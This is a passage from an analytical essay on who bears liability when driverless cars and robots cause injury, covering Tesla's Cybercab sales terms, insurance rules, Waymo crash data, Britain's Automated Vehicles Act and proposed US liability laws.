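His explanation is that a company that hires a contractor with little money may have to pay for the contractor's spills. In his example, an accident causes 1,000 of damage and the contractor has only 500. The company earns 79 if it does the work itself, carefully. If it hires the contractor, who takes less care, the two firms earn 86 between them, but only because the victims bear part of the loss. If there is a probability q that the company must pay the damage the contractor can't cover, the 86 falls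 to 86 − 10q, so contracting out is more profitable only when q is below 0.7. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the limit falls to about 0.57. Higher damages therefore encourage integration if courts often hold the hiring company responsible.

The jump in 1990 is suspiciously sudden, since the law passed only that August and the big companies owned about the same share of US tanker capacity in 1991 as in 1989. They may have chartered more ships, or Brooks may have missed a change in the records. But an increase would fit his other evidence, including a senior manager at Chevron's shipping business who thought the company could best limit the risk by running the ships itself.

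Robot companies look more like the oil companies than the chemical firms. Their accidents are sudden and visible, and a company that keeps updating a robot's software will struggle to deny that it controls the robot. Liability may therefore give them a modest reason to stay integrated, in addition to the data and speed they gain from it. But many oil companies kept their ships and moved them into subsidiaries, often with unfamiliar names. Exxon's shipping subsidiary became Sea-River, though the company denied that it was trying to avoid liability. An integrated robot firm could likewise move its fleet into a subsidiary and keep control of it.

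### Selling the Cybercab

Selling the machines moves some of the risk to customers. Tesla will probably sell few Cybercabs at first, since Musk expects the company to own most of them, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

Buyers must arrange their own insurance, but Tesla keeps most of the control. Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, reports these terms from the first sales agreements:

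- An owner can't sell the car without Tesla's permission. The penalty is at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely.
- An owner generally can't lend it to anyone without riding along, unless Tesla authorises the trip through its app.
- The car works only in areas that Tesla approves, and Tesla can change their boundaries.
- An owner can't use it for ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's authorisation.

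The agreements leave open how Tesla and the owner would divide liability for a crash. Suppose a privately owned Cybercab hits a cyclist in Austin with its owner inside. To win against the owner, the cyclist would normally have to show that he was careless. Usually he would have done nothing wrong, because he couldn't steer or brake, Tesla chose where the car could go, and the subscription covers routine maintenance. He might be to blame if, for example, he ignored a warning about a blocked camera. If he wasn't careless, his insurer would owe the cyclist nothing either, because liability insurance pays only what the insured person owes.

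She would therefore have to sue Tesla.

| Basis of the claim | Taxi that Tesla owns | Cybercab that a customer owns |
|---|---|---|
| Careless operation | Tesla, which sent the car out | The owner, who decided little, or Tesla if a court finds that it still ran the car |
| Defective design | Tesla, which may argue that it sells rides | Tesla, which clearly sold a product |
| Source of payment | Tesla | Tesla, or the owner's insurer if the owner is liable |

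Selling the car makes the product claim simpler but the negligence claim harder. The cyclist's lawyer could still use the sales terms to argue that Tesla operates the car in practice. The restrictions in those terms protect Tesla's business, but they are also good evidence of its control, whatever the Texas statute means by the "owner" of a driving system.

Florida is riskier for buyers. Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* lists Miami, Orlando and Tampa as supported cities. Florida courts treat a car as a dangerous instrument and make the owner pay when someone he lets drive it is careless, though there are limits on how much a private owner owes. Nobody knows whether the courts would apply that rule when the "driver" is Tesla's software.

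An injured owner would face different obstacles. Tesla's published subscription terms send disputes to arbitration and limit reimbursement to one monthly payment. If the Cybercab contract had the same limit, it would cap a claim at $299, but American courts generally don't enforce such limits for personal injuries from consumer goods.

Who pays will change if customers can earn money with the cars. Tesla's head of AI has suggested that customers may be able to join its taxi network from the second quarter of 2027, according to TechSpot. CleanTechnica (2026) described a scenario in which entrepreneurs buy a dozen or so Cybercabs and live off the fares. Such a business might form a company that owns only the cars, which would raise Shavell's problem again. Tesla would remain liable for defects, but a cyclist suing over the business's failure to clean the cameras might collect little beyond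 its insurance.

### The insurance that states require

Lawmakers can prevent some of this by requiring insurance. Alabama, for example, requires at least $100,000 of cover for a private driverless car and $1 million per accident for a commercially operated one, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). California requires $5 million from companies that test or deploy driverless cars. In Texas, a private owner needs only the cover required for any car, which starts at $30,000 per injured person. A crash like the one in *Benavides* would quickly exhaust any of these amounts.

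Large firms can often insure themselves by setting aside their own money and proving to the state that they can pay, as California allows. This makes little difference to a victim while the firm is rich. But a firm that insures itself lacks the scrutiny of an outside insurer, which would also investigate crashes, ask about safety and raise premiums for careless customers.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken the incentive to take care when they can't. The requirement can also keep out of the market firms that have little money but would do more good than harm. To judge how careful a small operator of a robot fleet is, an insurer would need the logs, software versions and test results, which the operator may have to get from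 the manufacturer.

An owner's insurer can also help find out what went wrong. After paying a claim, it can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash, so an independent insurer that had paid for several Cybercab crashes would have the money and the motive to sue Tesla. But Tesla sells car insurance in Texas through its own insurance business. If Cybercab owners bought their policies from that business, their insurer would belong to the company it would otherwise have reason to sue.

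### Waymo's record

Insurers set prices from past claims, and driverless cars have few. In December 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Both injury claims were still open, and two are too few to estimate the injury rate precisely.

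*Rise of the machines* (2026), a newer study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses crash reports instead of claims. The researchers read the narratives that companies send to NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

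The study has the advantage of outside researchers, but it depends on the companies' own accounts, so its method would not have worked for Tesla's taxis while Tesla was withholding its narratives. More recently, in September 2026, Waymo itself calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

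An insurer can't work out from a low crash rate how much each crash will cost or who will have to pay. According to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade body, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before its members price driverless miles differently. Product claims may also cost more than ordinary claims, because they need experts and can lead to punitive damages.

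### Insuring a humanoid

Humanoids have no comparable record, and no general US rule requires their owners to insure them. Some states, including Arizona, require insurance for delivery robots. A warehouse that leases a humanoid would normally rely on its general liability policy for injuries to visitors and on workers' compensation for injuries to its staff. The manufacturer would need product liability insurance. In 2025, Chinese insurers began offering policies designed for humanoids that cover damage to the robot and injuries to other people.

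The wording of ordinary insurance policies could leave some harm uncovered. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026. It wrote them mainly for text and images, but an insurer might argue that they also apply to a model that generates a robot's movements. A family's home insurance may pay if a parent carelessly leaves a robot near a toddler. If the robot malfunctions through no fault of the family's, they probably owe an injured visitor nothing, and she has to pursue the manufacturer, as the cyclist would with Tesla.

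### Promises to accept liability

A manufacturer can avoid much of this confusion by agreeing to pay. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, announced that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz made a narrower commitment for Drive Pilot, a level 3 system for slow traffic on certain motorways. It accepted responsibility for malfunctions while the system was driving, provided the driver met their duties, such as taking over when asked. In July 2025 BYD, a Chinese carmaker, promised to cover losses from crashes caused by its automated parking system in China, so owners could claim from BYD instead of their insurer.

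BYD's promise would be the easiest for a driver to use because it specifies a situation and a way to claim. Volvo's was the broadest but the hardest to enforce. Samuelsson was describing future cars, and an American court would probably treat his statement as a declaration of policy unless a buyer could show that it was part of the deal. A specific promise about a car on sale can become an enforceable express warranty. But sales contracts often state that they replace anything the company said earlier, and a court may hold the buyer to that.

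The cyclist has a harder task because nobody promised her anything. She could argue that the company meant to benefit people its cars might injure, but courts want clear evidence of that. She could also show the promise to a jury if the company tried to blame the driver. She would be better protected if the sales contract committed the manufacturer to pay for any injury the car negligently causes while driving itself, and let the injured person enforce that commitment directly. Tesla's first Cybercab agreements, as Muller describes them, require the owner to buy insurance instead.

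## Laws and proposals that name one responsible company

Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and BYD each chose how much liability to accept, but Britain intends to make companies take responsibility by law. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which followed a four-year review by the country's Law Commissions, allows a vehicle to drive itself on the road only if a named company is responsible for how it drives. Most of the Act is not yet in force.

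### The self-driving entity and the operator

The company responsible for the driving is called the "authorised self-driving entity". The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, in the places and conditions listed in the authorisation. The entity must then keep the vehicle to that standard. It must also be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) suggests that being financially sound means having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties, though insurance might count towards this.

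If nobody in the vehicle is in a position to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems, such as a car stuck at roadworks. Running a driverless car on the road without such an operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills somebody. One company can hold both roles. The Department for Transport expects some to do so and has promised an integrated scheme for them.

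### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey and need a person who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. She has to hold a licence, stay sober and stay awake in the driving seat, but she doesn't have to watch the road. Prosecutors can't charge her over how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that the government can impose civil sanctions on the self-driving entity instead.

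If the car asks her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed runs out, unless the car then fails to cope safely with her not responding. The Act doesn't set how long she gets to respond, but a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds. She also loses immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car to make the feature work where the government hasn't authorised it.

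George McGee would not have had this immunity, because Autopilot needed him to watch the road. His car would have failed the self-driving test, and the law would have treated him as an ordinary driver. The British rules do more about the advertising in his case. From 7 January 2027, companies can't use words such as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" to market a car that the government has not recognised as able to drive itself, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

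### The insurer pays first

An earlier British law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation. If a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most property damage. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness, though the insurer can pay less if she was partly to blame. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who was liable to her, such as the carmaker.

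The insurer's claim is no easier than the injured cyclist's would have been, because the insurer still has to prove negligence, or a defect under a product liability law that dates from 1987. But under the Act, the cyclist gets paid without waiting for the result, and the technical dispute falls to the insurer, which has money, experts and other claims to compare.

An insurer can refuse to pay an owner who knowingly skipped a safety-critical software update, and can bill the owner for what it paid to other people. If the manufacturer installs every update itself, the insurer will rarely be able to do either.

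### Lying about safety

Under the 2024 Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to hand over safety information that the government has required, unless it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Individuals can be imprisoned because regulations can make a company nominate a person to be responsible for the information, and that person is guilty too unless she can prove that she took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to the offence is also guilty. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a type of accident, and an accident of that type then kills or seriously injures somebody.

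American prosecutors announced no charges against individuals over Cruise's false report. In Britain, the nominated person would have had a strong reason to watch the whole video before Cruise submitted the report.

The Act also covers a careless search like Tesla's for the *Benavides* snapshot. If the government had demanded the file, Tesla would have had to prove that it searched diligently. The government can also require a company to produce a particular worker for interview, even one with no other connection to Britain, probably including a remote assistant in the Philippines.

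These duties are owed to the government, and an injured cyclist can't use them. Officials who pass on the information without legal authority commit an offence. The cyclist may benefit indirectly, because regulations can require companies to share data with insurers.

The government can also suspend a vehicle's authorisation while it investigates, even if it suspects only a traffic offence. In Austin, NHTSA only asked Waymo whether it would pause operations at school times.

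### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The Act requires the government to appoint inspectors who identify what caused an accident without assigning blame. They can demand records, order people not to touch the evidence, question a witness before the police do and, usually with a warrant, search premises and seize equipment. American investigators rely more on the company's cooperation as a party to the investigation. Regulations can let outsiders take part in the inspectors' investigations, which would help when the only experts on a car work for the company that made it.

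The transport secretary will appoint the inspectors, who will be civil servants, and also authorises the vehicles, so an inspector might find it awkward to report that a car should never have been authorised. The NTSB, by contrast, is separate from the department that regulates cars. The British Act also leaves it to regulations whether reports must be published and whether courts can use them.

### What is in force

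| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays the victim first (2018 Act) | In force since April 2021 |
| Tampering offence extended to driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026, without the civil penalties for breaking the rules |
| Limits on marketing terms | From 7 January 2027 |
| Self-driving entities, operator licences, immunity, information offences and inspectors | Not yet operating |

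Digital Policy Alert gives the January date in *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and also lists what came into force in May. The government can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Its consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026, and Parliament must then approve the statement. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the government aims to implement the Act in 2027. Liu, who measures how far governments lag behind embodied AI, does not count consultations as a response. By that standard, Britain still lags on cars more than two years after Parliament passed the Act.

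In the meantime, the British rules are harsher on drivers than the Act intends. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in self-driving cars with a licensed driver behind the wheel. They used the ordinary private hire rules, so the driver stays legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). That makes the driver a good candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone. The insurer-first rule probably doesn't apply, because it covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor. When the service began, no company had finished even the first stage of getting a driverless permit in London.

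The government grants the permits, and Transport for London can only give or refuse its consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) proposes giving that power to Transport for London and requiring operators to show how they will share data and work with the emergency services.

### One crash under the British rules

Suppose the whole Act is in force, and a driverless taxi in Leeds runs a red light on a wet evening and hits a cyclist. Her losses are £400,000, and she is a quarter to blame because she was riding without lights. The depot had skipped a lens cleaning that the operator's licence required. The dirty camera misread the signal, and the model did not detect that the image was blurred.

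| Step (all figures invented) | One firm in both roles | Separate self-driving entity and operator |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the cyclist | The fleet's insurer pays £300,000 | The fleet's insurer pays £300,000 |
| Recovering the money | Probably little, since insurers can't normally sue their own customer over a loss they cover | The operator's insurer can claim from the self-driving entity if it proves a defect |
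| Penalty for the red light | The firm | The self-driving entity, unless the operator's breach was the whole cause |
| Penalty for the missed cleaning | The firm | The operator |
| Prosecution for careless driving | Nobody | Nobody |

The cyclist receives the same compensation either way. If a court held the two companies equally to blame, the insurer and the self-driving entity would each end up paying about £150,000.

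The arrangements differ more in what the government learns. With two companies, the self-driving entity can avoid a penalty for the red light only by showing that the missed cleaning "wholly caused" it. The operator wants to keep some of the blame on the model, so it will look for other times when the model didn't detect a blurred picture. Together they are likely to reveal both causes.

A single firm pays the penalties whichever cause officials find, but it would much rather they found a dirty lens than a flaw in the model, because cleaning lenses costs far less than retraining and retesting a model. The firm could truthfully report that a depot worker missed a cleaning, and the government might order it to improve its depots while every car in the fleet kept the flaw. Officials have the powers to find the flaw, but they would have to suspect it first. If the firm also owned the fleet's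 insurer, nobody outside the firm would have a financial reason to look.

### Paying without proof of a defect

British insurers still have to prove a defect to get their money back. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), by the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposes that makers of highly automated vehicles finance a fund that pays for bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, whether or not there was a defect. The fund would replace lawsuits against the manufacturers. It would start once these vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles, and ordinary law would apply until then.

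The fund would pay even the cyclist who was hidden by the parked lorry and whose design claim fails. Nobody would have to pay to replay the crash in simulation.

The drawback, as with the "computer driver" proposal, is that nobody would have to explain the crash. The fund could make up for some of this if manufacturers had to submit their logs with every claim and the fund published what it found. Charging each manufacturer according to its own record would also keep some pressure on those with the worst records.

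David Vladeck, a law professor who once ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that courts should hold the makers of a driverless car strictly liable for accidents that nobody can explain. To avoid sorting out which company contributed what, he suggests borrowing the idea of a "common enterprise" from consumer protection law, which makes companies that pursue a common aim jointly liable.

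Vladeck's proposal for common-enterprise liability would let the cyclist treat separate suppliers as one firm. It would add nothing against a firm that is already a single company. But if an integrated group put its taxis in a subsidiary with few assets, common-enterprise liability could let the cyclist hold the rest of the group liable without piercing the corporate veil.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. Whoever trains the model would then be strictly liable for the harm it causes. Because Weil is mainly worried about disasters too large for any company to pay for, he would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that show a developer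 risked such a disaster, and would require developers to carry insurance.

Few robot injuries come close to that scale, so the punitive part would seldom matter for them. The rest would matter most where the developer only licenses its model. Someone injured by a rented warehouse robot could sue a company like Physical Intelligence without showing that its model was defective. When one firm trains the model and runs the robot, the injured person can already sue the developer, and would only be spared having to prove a defect or carelessness.

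### Would strict liability keep safer machines off the road?

Strict liability can make a machine more expensive to use than a more dangerous human. Suppose human-driven taxis cause four injuries per million miles and driverless ones cause three, at $100,000 each. If the human drivers were careless in half of their accidents, their companies pay for two injuries under negligence law, or 20 cents a mile. Under strict liability, the driverless company pays for all three, or 30 cents a mile. Some passengers will then choose the cheaper, more dangerous taxi.

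One reply is that the comparison is unfair because the human drivers leave half their victims unpaid. If both companies paid for every injury, the human-driven taxis would cost 40 cents a mile. But legislatures are unlikely to make human drivers strictly liable, so in practice the objection still holds whenever the machine is only slightly safer.

It is weaker when the machine is much safer. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Waymo crashed about a third as often as human drivers. If the average crash costs about the same for both, a strictly liable Waymo would pay less than human drivers as long as those drivers pay for more than about a third of their crashes. They very probably do, since at least one driver is at fault in most collisions. A new entrant with a worse record than Waymo's would pay more, which is a large part of the rule's purpose.

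The over-deterrence argument is stronger for the model developer. A developer that licenses a household robot model for $300 a month receives only a small part of the benefit if the robot keeps an elderly man out of a care home, but under strict liability it could owe the whole cost if the robot breaks his hip. It may therefore withdraw the product or refuse to serve frail people. It could instead charge more or share the risk with the robot's maker by contract, though small developers have little power to negotiate.

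Insurers also worry that accidents may stop being independent. If 10,000 robots each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring somebody in a year, an insurer can expect about one claim and set a price. If a bad update raises the chance to 1 in 100, there will be about 100 claims, perhaps all within weeks. The problem is worst at an integrated firm that updates its whole fleet overnight. Insurers handle similar risks with limits on what they will pay, reinsurance, and conditions such as sending an update to a few hundred machines first, which would be useful in itself. If no insurer will cover a fleet even on those terms, homeowners ought to know that before one of its robots enters their house.

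### The case for less liability

Other proposals would reduce what companies owe. The law professor Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that once a manufacturer shows its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine's accidents by negligence instead of strict liability. He aims to speed up the replacement of dangerous human drivers.

A Florida bill that would have limited liability for automated driving died in March 2026, seven months after the *Benavides* verdict in the same state. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. The RISE Act does not appear to have become law.

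The strongest argument for limiting liability is that liability can delay technology that would save lives. If driverless cars prevent two-thirds of serious crashes, a year's delay in a big city leaves many people injured who otherwise would not have been. But this argument supports limits only if liability is what holds the companies back, and driverless taxis have spread quickly under ordinary law. The RISE Act at least requires disclosure in return for limits, which matters more when one firm controls every layer. If that firm's liability is reduced and it doesn't have to disclose anything, the public loses the information that lawsuits could reveal and gets no other source.

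### Proposals for robots

The British Act covers only road vehicles, so it would not help someone injured by a humanoid robot in a kitchen. Perlo and colleagues recommend compulsory testing and certification for embodied AI and clearer liability rules, and see industry standards as a stopgap until legislation arrives. They also warn against adding laws without considering existing ones, because the EU's AI Act and machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways.

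Liu proposes accountability rules for the whole stack that assign responsibility to whoever has control. Under such rules, BMW would be responsible for where it puts a Figure robot and who works near it, and Figure would be responsible for the robot and its model.

For that to work, an investigator must be able to find out which model version a robot was running, what that version was trained on and who approved its release. Europe's machinery rules will require part of this, a log of the safety software installed after sale.

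Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, who studies responsible technology, proposed a crash recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what the robot sensed and relevant data about its internal state. This would close the gap in Europe's liability rules when a firm never recorded a log. It would help less when a firm has the log but can't find it, unless outsiders could read the recorder without the firm's help. If the format were published, they would not need a hacker like the one in *Benavides*.

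In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues argue that accidents with social robots, such as those that help old people at home, deserve investigations as rigorous as those into air and rail accidents, which independent bodies carry out. Today, the company or the police usually investigate accidents with robots in American homes and on pavements.

| Proposal | With separate suppliers | With one firm in every layer |
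|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows control | Settles which company owes which duty | Little change, as the firm already controls everything except the customer's site |
| Traceable model versions | Shows whose update caused the fault | Shows when the fault appeared and who inside the firm approved it |
| Crash recorder | Gives the companies one record to argue over | Gives outsiders a second copy, if they can read it |
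| Independent investigator | Saves some duplicated work | Replaces the outside engineers that the firm doesn't have |

The recorder and the investigator are most useful against an integrated firm. Without the recorder, the investigator has to ask the firm what happened, and victims who can't afford an expert get no help from the recorder unless there is an investigator. Both would cost least to introduce now, while few homes have a humanoid robot and manufacturers can still design the recorder in.

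A national investigator couldn't send a team to every minor injury, so it would also need a threshold for choosing cases. A sensible one might be a hospital admission or any accident that several owners report. Manufacturers would have to report both kinds of case.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have become law.

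The bill would mainly end the argument over whether software is a product. That would help someone suing a company that supplied only a robot's model. It would help less against Tesla or Figure, whose machines are plainly products, though it might stop a driverless taxi firm from arguing that it sells only rides. The injured person would still have to prove the defect, and so would depend on discovery.

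The SAFE AI Act would change more, but it is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which sounds close to Weil's proposal. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would not override stronger state laws.

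The draft is about the most advanced AI models, so it might not apply to a model that only moves a robot's arms. If it did apply to an integrated robot firm, the resident evaluators could be more useful to injured people than the liability rule, because they would see the test results before the robots went on sale and, unlike Robert Gruendel at Figure, would not work for the company. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.
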